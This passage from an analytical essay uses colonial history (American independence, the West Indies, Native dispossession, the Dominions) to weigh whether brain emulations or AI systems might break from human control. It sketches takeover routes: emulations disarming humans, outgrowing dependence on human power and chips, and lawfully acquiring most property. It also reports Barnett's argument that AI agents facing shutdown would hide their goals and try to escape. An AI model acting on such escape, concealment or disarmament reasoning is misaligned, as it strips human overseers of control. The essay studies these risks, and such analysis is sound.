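| Carthage, about 525 BC | Some | Some | Yes | Little | Full | No | None | Peace with its parent |
| Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Yes, but shrinking | Some | Yes | Little | Yes | No | High | Left slowly by agreement |
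| Emulations | If fast | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely | Possible | High at first | Unknown |

The West Indies had communication delays, self-government and taxes without a vote, as the thirteen colonies did, but stayed loyal, so these three factors together aren't enough to cause a break. Canada and Australia grew and drifted somewhat in culture, but they left by agreement. Economic conflict looks like a better explanation because it was weak wherever a colony stayed on good terms with its parent country. But it isn't enough either, since Spain's colonies put up with heavy burdens for more than two centuries before they left. Neither communication delays nor taxation from abroad are necessary, since Rhodesia broke away without them.

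Dependence on the parent is the factor that best matches the outcomes. Britain's three most dependent groups of colonies either stayed or left peacefully, and most of the others broke away when they needed little from their parent. But Carthage remained friendly with Tyre even though it needed nothing from it, so an offshoot won't necessarily turn on its parent as soon as it can.

This pattern deserves limited trust because the table has only nine historical cases, while six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways. With so few cases, someone who knows the outcomes can nearly always find a condition that fits them. They may also be tempted to call a colony dependent because it stayed loyal.

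### Counting every colony in every year

Larger samples help with the selection problem. The sociologist David Strang used event-history analysis, a method that medical researchers also use to study how long patients survive. For colonies, the basic quantity is

rate of independence = colonies that become independent in a year ÷ colonies still dependent when the year began

If 100 colonies are dependent at the start of a year and five become independent during it, the annual rate of independence is 5 percent. Loyal colonies are evidence too, because each one counts toward the total every year until it leaves. Researchers can then check whether the rate was higher for older colonies, in certain periods or under certain kinds of government.

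Strang (1991), in *Global Patterns of Decolonization, 1500-1987*, found that the rate of decolonization varied greatly from one period to another but hardly at all with a colony's age. This counts against Turgot's comparison of colonies to ripening fruit. For example, Virginia was 169 years old and Georgia was 43 when they left together in 1776, while Barbados, founded in 1627, stayed until 1966. Strang concluded that the main causes lay outside the colonies and included the presence of one dominant world power, the spread of anticolonial ideas, and the example of other colonies becoming independent.

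A colony's age isn't the same as its size or wealth, so the result doesn't rule out growth as a cause. Few Europeans settled in most of the colonies acquired after 1880, so a pattern across all colonies may not hold for settler colonies.

Strang and Adelman also disagree about whether colonies followed each other's example. Strang thinks independence spread within and between empires, and the pace in Africa supports him, since 33 colonies there became independent between 1957 and 1966. Adelman says that the idea of independence was "anything but contagious" among the Spanish and Portuguese colonies before 1814, even though the United States had shown a generation earlier that it could work. Perhaps an example matters more once the parent countries have stopped believing in their right to rule.

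Strang's other work explains why they might stop. In several studies, including one covering 1870 to 1987, he argued that parent countries with broad citizenship at home make decolonisation more likely. *British and French political institutions and the patterning of decolonization*, his 1994 chapter, describes how the gap between people in Britain and France and colonised peoples grew as the former won more political and social rights. The British and French governments were unwilling to make the colonised full members, yet reluctant to crush movements that used their own ideas against them. *The Inner Incompatibility of Empire and Nation*, his 1992 paper, adds that countries with broad citizenship tend to create colonial legislatures, which then make claims to autonomy.

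A democracy that denied emulations the vote would have the same difficulty, whereas a dictatorship might find it easier to go on ruling them.

If Strang is right that outside events matter more than age, running emulations faster may not make them break away sooner. Suppose an emulation society has a 1 percent chance of breaking away each year. If the risk comes from events among biological humans, such as wars and elections, it builds up in calendar years, and the chance of a break within the next calendar year is 1 percent. If it comes from developments inside the emulation society, it builds up in subjective years, and at a speed-up of 1,000 the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 percent. The colonial evidence favours outside causes, which is mildly reassuring, but colonies and their mother countries aged at the same rate, so the evidence can't separate the effects of calendar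 time from those of subjective time.

### Power, chips and law

Emulations would at first depend on biological humans more completely than Jamaica's planters depended on Britain. People would run the power stations and chip factories, and human courts would decide who owned them. If emulations followed the pattern in the table, they would stay loyal while they were this dependent. But dependence on humans for power, chips and court rulings would work differently in each case, and some kinds would probably last longer than others.

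A power cut would take effect immediately, but it would not necessarily kill any emulations, because their saved states could survive without electricity and run again if someone chose to restart them. Emulations with a little power of their own could also ration it by slowing down. A city of emulations running at 1,000 times human speed could cut the electricity it uses for thinking to about a thousandth by slowing to human speed, as Hanson's retirees would. The city would lose its main advantage over biological humans, but it could keep running, whereas colonists in a besieged town could not have lived on a thousandth of their food.

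An embargo on chips would take much longer to work. If chips lasted five years, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would have 5,000 subjective years before their last chips wore out. The embargo would hurt sooner by stopping growth, so it would matter most to emulations who expected to multiply.

Law enforcement offers the closest parallel with the West Indies. Planters wanted British soldiers because they feared the people they had enslaved. Rich emulation clans might likewise fear the poorer copies who worked for them, and biological humans who controlled the power supply could promise to stop a revolt by cutting the power. Such clans would be able to lead a break with humanity but would have a strong reason not to. But soldiers in Jamaica could march as fast as rebels, whereas human police would be far too slow to control fast emulations. The clans would need emulation guards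 or an automatic cut-off, and might then decide that they no longer needed the humans.

Planters normally feared a slave revolt more than the British navy. Emulations would have more reason than the planters did to fear the people who protected them, and so more reason to build their own power stations, even if they had no other quarrel with humans.

How long that took would depend on whether their industry outgrew their population. If emulations could supply 1 percent of their own power and hardware, and that share doubled every two months, they would supply all of it in a little over 13 months. If their population grew as fast as their industry, the share would stay at 1 percent and they would remain dependent. Even then, that 1 percent might be enough for a small group of rebels.

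West Indian dependence lasted much longer because it came from how the islands' society worked, and it deepened as the plantation economy grew. Each new plantation needed more enslaved workers, so the planters' fear of revolt grew with their wealth. Their loyalty later harmed their interests. Commonplace's *The American Revolution, the West Indies, and the Future of Plantation British America* argues that the break separated slave societies on the islands from those on the mainland and left them less able to unite against outsiders. Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, and the planters could not stop it. In 1865, after an uprising by Black Jamaicans at Morant Bay, Jamaica's assembly voted to abolish itself and accept direct rule from London, partly because its white members feared that Black voters would one day control it.

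The thirteen colonies almost stopped needing British protection in 1763, when France gave up Canada in a single treaty. Emulations could stop needing biological workers almost as abruptly if a firm built robots that could run a power station and a chip factory without people. The firm would probably do this to save on wages, and its biological shareholders might well approve.

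## Whether biological humans resemble the mother country or the native peoples

If emulations are like the American colonists, biological humans may resemble the Powhatans more than the British, because they would share a planet with emulations. The British lost the war but kept nearly everything else, and they lived across an ocean from the colonists. The Virginia Company built Jamestown in the Powhatans' territory.

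### Britain after the war

Britain's wealth did not depend on ruling America, although many people in Britain had believed it did. Britain reopened the trade in May 1783, and Americans who had gone without most foreign goods for eight years rushed to buy. From 1784 to 1786 they imported £7.6 million of British goods and sold Britain only £2.5 million of their own. They had hoped to trade more with France, but French merchants charged more for worse goods and disliked giving credit. In 1792 Britain was still America's best customer and bought twice as much as France did.

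The Omohundro Institute notes that English merchants kept easy access to American customers, while American ships lost the West Indian ports they had relied on. Congress had no power to retaliate. Independence was expensive for Americans, whose income per person fell by an estimated 15 percent between 1774 and 1781.

The Alexander Hamilton Society's *1776* describes a tense peace between Britain and the United States after independence, with disputes over trade, frontiers and debts, until the United States declared war in 1812. But the Americans never came close to conquering Britain in that war or in the Revolutionary War. Britain kept its farms, factories and navy, and it still made things that Americans wanted.

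Biological humans could not count on either advantage. Emulations would live on the same planet and could do most human jobs for less, so humans would have little labour to sell them and would mostly have property to offer, such as land, mines and power stations. Native Americans were in a similar position when their neighbours wanted their land but had little use for their labour.

### What happened beyond the Appalachians

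In 1763 Native Americans alarmed by the British victory over France captured several British forts. That October George III reserved the land west of the Appalachians for them. Only the Crown could buy it, and settlers already living there had to leave. The king complained of "great Frauds and Abuses" in earlier purchases, according to the text of his proclamation in the Maryland State Archives. Many colonists thought he had sided with the Native Americans, according to Mount Vernon's *Proclamation Line of 1763*.

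The king's protection was weak. He had reserved the land only "for the present", and most colonists ignored the line without fear of punishment, according to A+E Networks' *Remembering the Proclamation of 1763*. In 1767 George Washington told his agent to buy land beyond it, because he considered the ban "a temporary expedient to quiet the minds of the Indians". Britain moved the line west the following year. In 1783 it gave the United States the land as far as the Mississippi, in a treaty that did not mention the native peoples living there, though many had fought for Britain.

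Under a law of 1790, the new government took over the Crown's exclusive right to acquire native land, as Teaching American History's *Royal Proclamation of 1763* explains. But many American voters, unlike British ministers, wanted to farm in Ohio. After the Indian Removal Act of 1830, the government forced tens of thousands of native people to move west of the Mississippi, and many died of exposure on the way, according to National Geographic's *Mapping how the U.S. forcibly took Indigenous lands*. The news outlet ICT estimates that the United States took 1.5 billion acres of native land between 1776 and 1887, or about four-fifths of the area of the lower 48 states.

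*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) compares the earliest recorded territories of Native nations in those states with their land today. The total area fell by 93.9 percent, or by 98.9 percent if land shared by several nations is counted once for each of them. About 42 percent of the nations have no land recognised as theirs by the federal government or a state. The others hold, on average, 2.6 percent of their former area. The researchers measured the old territories in whole counties and the modern ones by exact boundaries, which may exaggerate the loss. However, they think gaps in the records made them underestimate the original total.

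American independence may not have caused these losses. Settlers had been taking land for more than 150 years before 1776, and they also took it in colonies that stayed loyal. In Canada, the Proclamation of 1763 remained the basis for treaties with native peoples. But Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *250th Anniversary of the Royal Proclamation of 1763* credits it with the "orderly opening" of southern Ontario and later the West to settlement. Reserves now cover well under one percent of Canada. In Australia, the British government took the land without making treaties.

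Settlers' loyalty to London did little to protect native peoples. If biological humans are in the native peoples' position, it may matter less whether emulations declare independence, because emulations who obeyed every human law and accepted human government might still buy up what biological humans need to live on.

Biological humans would also have no equivalent of the Crown to restrain emulations for them, so they would have to protect themselves through their own governments. Those governments might try harder than George III did to protect native peoples. But trying hard to restrain emulations could also provoke them to break away, much as white Rhodesians left the empire to keep control over the Black majority.

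### Land, labour and elimination

The historian Patrick Wolfe argued in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006) that settlers try to dissolve native societies and build their own on the land they seize. This "logic of elimination" has often led to genocide, but he treated the two as distinct because settlers can also eliminate a society by moving or absorbing its members. Lorenzo Veracini, another historian in the field, distinguishes settlers, who need land and order the local people to leave, from colonisers who need labour and order them to work.

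Wolfe (2013), in *The Settler Complex*, adds that settlers usually tried to use native labour first. They mostly gave up, partly because native workers could escape to friends nearby and so many died of diseases that settlers had brought. Settlers then imported slaves, convicts or indentured servants. In the American South, slaveholders had a financial motive to keep enslaved people alive, and the enslaved population kept growing after imports ended in 1808. Slaveholders had no such motive to preserve the Choctaws and Cherokees. The government removed some 70,000 native people from the region, and slaveholders brought in hundreds of thousands of enslaved workers to grow cotton there.

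Wolfe also mentions exceptions, such as the Andean mines and Australian cattle stations, where colonisers kept using native workers. Some historians object that his theory makes elimination look inevitable and neglects the long periods when native nations withstood settlers. But the distinction between wanting people's work and wanting their land is useful even if elimination wasn't inevitable.

Emulations could supply their own labour more completely than any settlers, since they could copy themselves. At first they would need biological humans to build and maintain their hardware, but that need might not protect us for long. The first colonists at Jamestown depended on Powhatan corn, and the Powhatans might have destroyed the colony by refusing to sell any. Once the colonists could feed themselves and grow tobacco for profit, they wanted Powhatan fields.

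### What emulations would want that we have

Emulations crowded into a few cities would need much less space than farmers, so they might rarely compete with biological humans for places to live. Hanson doubts that many emulations would move to other planets, because travel would seem so slow to them. At 1,000 times human speed, a three-day trip to the Moon would take eight subjective years, and a seven-month trip to Mars nearly 600. Emulations could switch off for the journey, but they would reach Mars centuries out of date. Biological humans would therefore lack the distance that protected Britain.

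Even groups that live apart can compete for the same resources. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power. If an emulation economy matched this and then doubled its energy use six or seven times, it would need about 2,000 terawatts. If nuclear plants supplied that power, their waste heat would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels might avoid some of that heat, but they would have to cover about a third of the world's land. The economy Hanson describes doubles every month. If its energy use doubled as quickly, emulations could reach 2,000 terawatts within seven months of matching humanity's present consumption.

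Hanson expects emulation hardware to use much less energy than a brain running at the same speed. That would only delay the problem, since a tenfold gain in efficiency would allow just over three more doublings. Caplan thinks monthly doubling is absurd. In a reply to Hanson, he argues that planning rules, scarce resources and other bottlenecks would hinder it, and that even if emulations arrived, one chance in a million would be a generous estimate. Slower growth would give biological humans years or decades to prepare instead of months.

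Emulations could make the Earth unpleasant for us without disliking us. By the mid-1880s, commercial hunters had killed nearly all the bison on the American plains, mostly for their hides, and left the peoples who lived on bison without their main food. Emulations wouldn't need the crops and mild weather that biological humans need. According to Hanson, their cities would be so hot that the water leaving the cooling pipes might be nearly boiling.

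Living in a few megacities would also make emulations vulnerable. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, points out in Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* that a few big bombs could kill the entire population there. Unlike Native Americans, biological humans with nuclear weapons could therefore deter an attack. But emulations would have a strong reason to disarm them first.

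### Humans as retirees

Hanson's main reason for hope is that people rarely kill or rob the retired, who own a lot and no longer work. In a passage that Caplan quotes, he calls it "a reasonable hope" that biological humans will become the retirees of the new world. Emulations may be reluctant to take our property or exterminate us if they share our legal, financial and political systems, or use closely connected ones, and keep many social ties to us. He therefore recommends mixing human and emulation institutions. He expects our share of the world's wealth to fall while its total value rises fast.

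Retirees today are safe partly because workers expect to be old one day. Emulations would not expect to become biological humans, but in Hanson's forecast they also retire, after a few subjective centuries, when their minds have become too inflexible to compete. Many would then run slowly and live on savings. Working emulations would therefore have a reason to support laws that protect slow, unproductive owners, and biological humans might benefit from the same laws.

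American history after independence partly supports him. In 1794 the United States and Britain agreed never to confiscate private debts, bank deposits or government bonds held by each other's citizens, even in wartime. Americans wanted to keep borrowing, so they had a reason to respect British property. By 1803 foreigners, many of them British, held more than half of the American federal debt.

The same government did not protect the Cherokees. They adopted a written constitution in 1827, ran their own courts and printed a newspaper. When Georgia claimed authority over them, they went to the Supreme Court, which ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. Georgia ignored the ruling and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. Soldiers drove most of the Cherokees west in 1838, and thousands died.

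Hanson could answer that the Cherokee and white economies were not closely connected. Georgia gave Cherokee land to white citizens by lottery without causing any bank to fail. White landowners had little reason to fear for their own titles, because the law treated Cherokees as a separate class who could not testify against white people. A legislature of emulations could likewise protect retired emulations without protecting biological retirees. His argument therefore needs institutions so intertwined that nobody could take our property without damaging everyone else's. It would also help if emulations still needed our savings, as Americans needed British loans, but we would matter less as lenders as our share of the world's wealth fell.

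Shared property law can make people easier to dispossess. Under the Dawes Act of 1887, the United States divided Native nations' common land into private plots and sold much of the rest to settlers. Many Native owners later sold their plots or lost them through fraud or unpaid taxes. Farrell and colleagues cite a common estimate that Native Americans lost 90 million acres through this policy.

Baum expects something similar to happen to our investments. He thinks Hanson is too optimistic, because very clever emulations "should figure out a way" to take all our income, and we would then die out unless they gave us welfare. He doesn't explain how they would do it, but fast negotiators could offer slow ones bad deals, as speculators did with the Dawes plots. Biological humans could hire emulations to negotiate for them, or put their property in trusts that they could not sell. But Native Americans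 have had trouble with trustees too, and in 2009 the American government agreed to pay $3.4 billion to settle a lawsuit over its mismanagement of land and money it held in trust for them.

Caplan's objection that small risks add up over the hundred or so generations of emulations in a year applies here too. He calculated a risk of about 40 percent a year, which would reach 63 percent in two years, the longest Hanson expects the era of emulations to last. To keep the risk below 1 percent a year, each generation's chance of seizing our property would have to be about 0.01 percent. The calculation assumes that the risk never falls, but respect for property might grow stronger the longer it is practiced. Hanson replied that he had offered a hope and few guarantees, and that he could say little about what would happen after those one or two years.

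### Earth people and space people

Hanson also argues that fearing our successors is itself a mistake. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, a 2023 Quillette article about AI in general rather than emulations, he says that people now pass on most of what shapes behaviour through culture rather than DNA, and that they are giving AIs human habits such as friendship, laughter, trade and law. He concludes that AIs will be our descendants, and argues that natural selection favours creatures that help their descendants, even very strange ones.

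Hanson imagines someone who wants to forbid people to leave Earth. This person argues that space is bigger, so space people will eventually dominate and might even kill everyone on Earth. Hanson thinks it is a mistake to take Earth's side in this rivalry before any space people exist, when both sides would be our descendants. He allows that once both exist, it might make sense for each to support its own side.

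An English writer in 1606 could have given the same warning against sending settlers to Virginia. He would have been right that their descendants would one day outnumber the English and defeat them in a war. England still had little reason to regret the colony, but the Powhatans, whom the English had not consulted, had a great deal. Hanson's example is reassuring partly because his space people leave. If he is right that emulations would avoid space travel, they would stay on Earth with us.

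Hanson also makes an exception for people who expect their own descendants to be badly suited to space. If nearly all emulations were copies of 1,000 people, the equivalent exception would cover almost everyone else. In his review, Baum adds that space people would certainly be conscious but emulations might not be, and that a world that passed to unconscious emulations would lose what makes life worth living.

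### Whether the law would still bind

Hanson accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it by treating its difference from us as a threat. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, agrees that this is a real danger but replies that some differences deserve fear. If Bob likes murder and most people don't, they are right to worry when he gains power. Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that companies will train AIs to fit into a human economy to the claim that AIs will have values like ours. He also thinks Hanson takes for granted that laws will keep protecting us when AIs hold most of the hard power.

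Hanson also argues that human values will change drastically even without AI, so we have no special reason to fear AI's values. The ancient Greeks might have been horrified by us, and we are glad they didn't stop us from existing. Carlsmith answers that almost any being, including one that loves suffering, is glad of the process that created it. He would instead ask whether the Greeks would approve of us after careful reflection. If Aristotle would have come to see that slavery was wrong, he had no reason to prevent our values. But Hanson denies that reasoning had much to do with the change. Carlsmith thinks that if Hanson is right, people who care about the future have more reason to try to influence its values, though he is uneasy about how much control that might involve.

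Carlsmith's first complaint is much weaker for emulations, because a faithful copy of a person would start with that person's values. His point about hard power applies to emulations just as strongly. English settlers and Powhatans were equally human, and settlers who treated one another decently under their own laws still took Powhatan land.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson on other grounds, arguing that clever people could perhaps overpower everyone else but don't try, because they don't think of themselves as one side. AIs may not unite against humans either, and any that plotted to would risk exposure each time they recruited another. Another commenter replied that the result might be much the same for humans even if AIs didn't unite.

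American settlers never formed a single coalition against Native Americans. Colonies, land companies and squatters competed with one another, which made them take land faster. George Washington, for example, hurried his agent because he expected rivals to claim the best plots. Similarly, divisions among emulations would make a planned seizure of power less likely, but they would not stop rival clans and firms from each acquiring a little more of what biological humans own.

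Emulations would have relatives among the people whose resources they wanted, whereas the settlers' relatives were in England or in the colonies with them. But if each of the 1,000 people who were copied to make most emulations had 150 friends and relatives, those ties would extend to at most 150,000 people, or about one biological human in 50,000. The rest of us would be strangers to nearly every emulation. Personal ties would protect many more people if most families had a member who had become an emulation and those emulations had enough power to object when others took their families' property.

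## Terms on which offshoots stayed attached

Most biological humans would have no friends or relatives among the emulations, so they would need an agreement that emulations would keep for reasons other than personal ties. Two serious proposals to keep the American colonies attached to Britain failed, one made by a colonist before the war and the other by the British government midway through it. Canada, Australia and New Zealand later reached terms with Britain that lasted for generations.

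### Galloway in 1774 and Carlisle in 1778

Joseph Galloway, the speaker of Pennsylvania's assembly, presented his *Plan of Union* to the Continental Congress on 28 September 1774. The plan proposed an American legislature for business that concerned more than one colony, or the colonies and Britain together. The colonial assemblies would elect its Grand Council every three years, and the king would appoint a President General with a veto. Each colony would run its own internal affairs. Either Parliament or the Grand Council could propose a general law, but both had to approve it. In wartime the Council could vote money for the Crown without Parliament's approval.

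The plan would have given the colonists a veto over general taxes without requiring them to send anyone to London. John Adams's notes of the debate, in *Diary of John Adams, volume 2*, record that Edward Rutledge of South Carolina called it "almost a perfect Plan". Richard Henry Lee of Virginia asked how the colonies had managed for 160 years before 1763, and said he couldn't accept such changes to their legislatures without consulting his constituents. Patrick Henry thought Britain would bribe the new legislature.

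Congress put the plan aside and rejected it on 22 October. The encyclopedia article *Galloway's Plan of Union* gives the margin as one vote. James M. Smith (2022), in *Joseph Galloway's Plan of Union*, says all thirteen colonies voted against it, which can't be right because Georgia had sent no delegates. Smith also says Congress struck the plan from its journal and left no record of the vote, so the margin is hard to establish. If Congress had approved the plan, it would still have gone to Parliament, whose members would have had to give up the supremacy they prized.

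Galloway's double veto would also have been slow, because every general law would have had to cross the Atlantic for approval. Under a similar rule, emulations running 1,000 times faster than biological humans would want a long list of emergencies in which they could act alone, and almost any problem could become an emergency while they waited for humans to approve a response.

Britain made its own offer after an American army captured a British one at Saratoga in October 1777. In an act reproduced in Mother Bedford's *Historical Documents*, Parliament gave up taxing the colonies for revenue. It could still charge duties to regulate trade, but each colony would keep the money collected there. Parliament also repealed the 1774 act that had cut back self-government in Massachusetts.

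The Earl of Carlisle and two other commissioners then sailed to America with wider powers. Their letter of 9 June 1778, which appears in the Continental Congress' *Response to British Peace Proposals*, offered every privilege "short of a total separation of interest". Britain would allow freer trade, help with American debts and keep no troops in the states without the consent of Congress or the assemblies. The states would control their own laws and revenue, and could send agents to speak in Parliament. Congress answered on 17 June that it would discuss peace only if Britain recognised American independence or withdrew its forces.

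Before Congress settled its answer that day, its president, Henry Laurens, gave General Gates his own view of the offer in *Letter from Henry Laurens to Horatio Gates*. If Britain had made a solid offer of these terms earlier, he wrote, Americans would "joyfully have embraced" it, but now "the Door is shut". He also thought this offer was not solid, because Parliament could still refuse to ratify whatever the commissioners agreed.

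France was another obstacle. Simner (2021), in *A Further Evaluation of the Carlisle Peace Commission's Initiative*, notes that under the alliance of February 1778 neither France nor the United States could make peace without the other's consent. Simner also found that only 31 of the 80 eligible delegates were present for the "unanimous" vote, and wonders whether a fuller Congress might have been more open to reconciliation. But according to *Peace Commission of Carlisle*, Congress itself circulated the British proposals, and crowds burned them. This suggests that the refusal had support outside Congress, though the crowds weren't a fair sample of the public.

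Galloway's plan came early enough but failed because it left Parliament with more power than his opponents would accept. Carlisle's terms might have satisfied most of those opponents in 1774, but they came too late, in 1778, when the colonists had an army, a powerful ally and a government of their own.

### Adam Smith's union

Adam Smith thought Britain had overlooked the ambition of colonial leaders. In a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) reprinted in Owl Eyes' *Of Colonies*, he observed that shopkeepers and attorneys had become statesmen who expected to found a great empire and would rather fight than return to obscurity.

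Adam Smith proposed that any colony that left the rebel confederacy should pay the same taxes as Britain, enjoy the same freedom of trade, and get seats in Parliament in proportion to the taxes it paid. He wanted to give ambitious Americans the chance to compete for high office in the empire instead of minor posts in the colonies. He thought America might pay more tax than Britain in little more than a century, and he accepted that the seat of the empire would then naturally move there. The British would by then be a minority in a legislature across the Atlantic.

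The gentry who ran Parliament were unlikely to accept Smith's plan for a union, since they would not give Americans even a quarter of the seats. A writer in *Reason* doubts that Smith meant the plan seriously, partly because he later called such a union politically hopeless in *Thoughts on the State of the Contest with America* (1778). According to Gregg's *Economist and Revolutionary* (2026), Smith wrote this memorandum after Saratoga at the request of the government's Solicitor-General. But he also wrote in it that union would do more than any other plan for the empire's prosperity, and that it had no supporters except "here and there a solitary philosopher like myself". He may have believed in the plan without expecting anyone to adopt it.

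Under Smith's rule, emulations would gain seats as they grew without having to threaten anyone, but the change would come quickly. Suppose emulations pay 1 percent of all taxes at first, their payments double every month, and biological humans' payments stay the same. Emulations would have half the seats in less than seven months. Biological humans could work out that date before they signed, so they would face the commitment problem again and want guarantees that a later majority of emulations could not repeal.

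Smith also described a friendly separation, in which Britain would let the colonies go and sign a trade treaty with them. He expected their old affection to revive and make them "faithful, affectionate, and generous allies". He did not think any country would do this, because it would hurt national pride and cost the ruling class too many jobs. In his memorandum he considered a way around these objections. Britain could appear to restore the old system while arranging for it to lead gradually to independence, a plan that American leaders would understand but the British public would not. Smith thought no British government could keep such a secret. Britain later did something similar in Canada without a secret plan.

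### Self-government by stages

After the Canadian rebellions of 1837, Britain sent Lord Durham to investigate. His 1839 report recommended responsible government, in which the governor takes the advice of ministers who have the support of the elected assembly. London would keep control of the constitution, foreign relations, external trade and public land. Durham also wanted to unite Upper and Lower Canada so that English speakers would outnumber French speakers and eventually absorb them.

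Lord John Russell, the minister for the colonies, objected to responsible government because London might order a governor to do one thing while his Canadian ministers advised another. A governor who obeyed London would make responsible government meaningless, and one who followed his ministers would be the head of an independent state. Hutchinson had seen the same difficulty in Massachusetts in 1773. Nobody solved it in theory, but from 1848 governors in Nova Scotia and Canada generally followed their ministers on domestic matters, and London let them.

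The new system faced a hard test in 1849, when Canada's assembly voted to compensate people for property damaged in the rebellion, including some who had sympathised with the rebels. The governor, Lord Elgin, had doubts about the bill but signed it. An English-speaking crowd in Montreal attacked his carriage and burned down the parliament building. The British government supported Elgin, and later that year some Montreal merchants called for Canada to join the United States. Concessions to one group in an offshoot can drive away another group that had counted on the parent's protection.

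Durham's list of reserved powers did not last. In 1859 Canada raised its duties on imported manufactures, and Sheffield's manufacturers asked the British government to intervene. Canada's finance minister, Alexander Galt, replied that Canadians would decide their own taxes even if the British government disapproved. The government let the duties stand. Britain had repealed the Navigation Acts ten years earlier and adopted free trade, so it no longer had much reason to control its colonies' trade.

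New Zealand and most of the Australian colonies gained responsible government in the 1850s. Together with Canada and a few others, they became known as Dominions. In 1926 Britain and the Dominions declared that they were equal in status. The Statute of Westminster (1931) gave this legal force by ending the British Parliament's power to legislate for a Dominion without its request and consent. Australia took until 1942 to adopt the statute's main provisions, and New Zealand took until 1947.

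These terms probably lasted because Britain lost little by each concession, and because the colonists wanted nothing from Britain that they could have taken by force. The colonists also depended on British buyers, lenders and warships, so it is hard to know how much of their loyalty came from good terms. Ireland suggests that the terms alone weren't enough. It became a Dominion in 1922 after a guerrilla war, with a legal status modelled on Canada's, but it loosened its ties with Britain as fast as it could and left the Commonwealth in 1949.

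The two world wars tested the Dominions' ties to Britain. In 1914 Britain's declaration of war bound the Dominions too, but each decided how much help to send. New Zealand sent about 100,000 people overseas from a population of just over a million, and about 18,000 died. By 1939 the Dominions could stay out, and Ireland did. Canada declared war a week after Britain, following a debate in its parliament. South Africa's parliament voted 80 to 67 to join.

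Canadians and New Zealanders still cared about Britain after separating from it politically, but loyalty was strongest among people with recent ties to it. About two-thirds of the first Canadian troops to sail in 1914 had been born in Britain, while many French Canadians opposed conscription. Newly scanned emulations might likewise feel closer to biological humans than copies with centuries of separate experience would.

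Self-government usually made things worse for indigenous peoples, because it gave power over them to the settlers who wanted their land. When Western Australia gained responsible government in 1890, London left the welfare of Aboriginal people to a board under the governor and required the colony to spend at least £5,000 a year on them, or 1 percent of its revenue if that was more. The colonists resented this arrangement, and in 1897 London let them abolish it. A New Zealand law of 1863 allowed the government to take land from Māori whom it considered rebels, and the government confiscated more than a million hectares, though it later returned some. Canada took over Indian affairs from London in 1860, then banned important ceremonies and sent indigenous children to boarding schools meant to erase their culture.

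Britain kept the settlers' friendship partly by giving up its already weak protection of other people, such as the Māori. Biological humans could make the same mistake by giving rich emulation clans control over poorer emulations. If humans are instead in the position of the Māori, self-government for emulations would be safe for humans only if it gave emulations no power over human land and livelihoods.

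### Legal freedom for artificial minds

Matthew Barnett, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, and Maria Sekatskaya have proposed terms for AI systems, not emulations, so applying those terms to emulations is an inference.

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett expects that some AI agents will soon have goals of their own but won't yet be powerful enough to take over the world. If people can modify or shut them down at any time, these agents will have a reason to hide their goals and try to escape. Barnett would let them own themselves, hold property and sign contracts. An AI that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible could then buy a factory openly, and would risk losing the factory if it broke the law. He would also keep some technical controls.

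A commenter replied that AIs would look for ways around whatever rules people set. For example, he said, an AI that could own property might still profit from secretly starting a pandemic. Barnett answered that people with different goals usually manage to live in peace, and cited Fearon's argument that wars come from failed bargaining. The commenter thought this peace depended on almost everyone strongly wanting to fit in with their own culture, which AIs might not want. He added that some of the bargains would be extortion, which an AI could repeat with a higher demand each time.

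Emulations would share the human wish to fit in, so Barnett's proposal may suit them better than the AIs he wrote about. But by the 1770s American colonists wanted to fit in with a culture that was partly their own, so a Boston merchant who kept to the boycott of British goods was fitting in with his neighbours.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein argue that if AIs have no legal rights, they and humans will be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Giving AIs the basic private-law rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage could change this by making trade possible. The example below uses invented numbers to show how.

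| What the two sides do | Payoffs without trade | Payoffs when trade is worth 3 to each side |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the peace | 5 each | 8 each |
| Only one attacks | 6 for the attacker, 1 for the victim | 6 for the attacker, 1 for the victim |
| Both attack | 2 each | 2 each |

Without trade, a side that expects peace gets 6 by attacking and 5 by holding back. If it expects an attack, it gets 2 by fighting and 1 by holding back, so it attacks either way. With trade, peace is worth 8, and neither side gains by attacking as long as it trusts the other to hold back. By allowing trade, rights therefore make peace possible, though they don't guarantee it.

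In this example, trade keeps the peace only if it is worth more than 1 to the AIs. Emulations that could do nearly every human job more cheaply might soon gain less than that from trading with us, and something else would then have to keep the peace.

The American colonists already had these private rights: they owned land, sued in court and traded with Britain. They fought over public law, meaning who could tax them and make their laws. With private rights, an emulation might no longer fear deletion or theft, but it could still want its own government, as George Washington did.

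In *Against Coercion* (2026), Sekatskaya proposes a "synthetic social contract" between humans and AIs, which rests on two rights. Deleting an AI would be a crime, and each AI would own its weights (the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves) and the computing hardware it needs. People would extend rights gradually as each side earned the other's trust. She expects AIs to keep the contract partly because they would need humans to maintain power grids and supply chains. The contract would also protect AIs from one another, so they would help to stop any that broke it. She admits that none of this guarantees peace, and leaves open how the law should treat minds that can copy themselves.

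That question would arise immediately for emulations. If most of them were temporary copies that ended after a short task, a ban on deletion would outlaw their normal way of working. The law might treat a stored copy as still alive, but someone would then have to decide whether it had a right to run again and who would pay for it.

Letting emulations own their hardware is the riskier half of her contract. They would no longer fear being switched off, because humans would no longer be able to do it, but this would also remove most of the dependence that kept colonies like Jamaica loyal.

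Biological humans could also lose control with no rebellion and no change in anyone's values. Suppose a court rules that an emulation of a citizen is still a citizen. The emulation and its copies could then earn, save, vote and stand for office. Competition might keep most of them poor, but those that owned scarce hardware could grow very rich. Within a few years emulations might lawfully own most firms and elect most governments. Voters who regretted the ruling would find it hard to reverse, much as the Board of Trade failed to recover powers that colonial assemblies had grown used to. AIs with the same rights could do the same, but emulations would find it easier to win those rights because they would remember being human and could ask as former neighbours.

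### Terms for an offshoot that doubles every month

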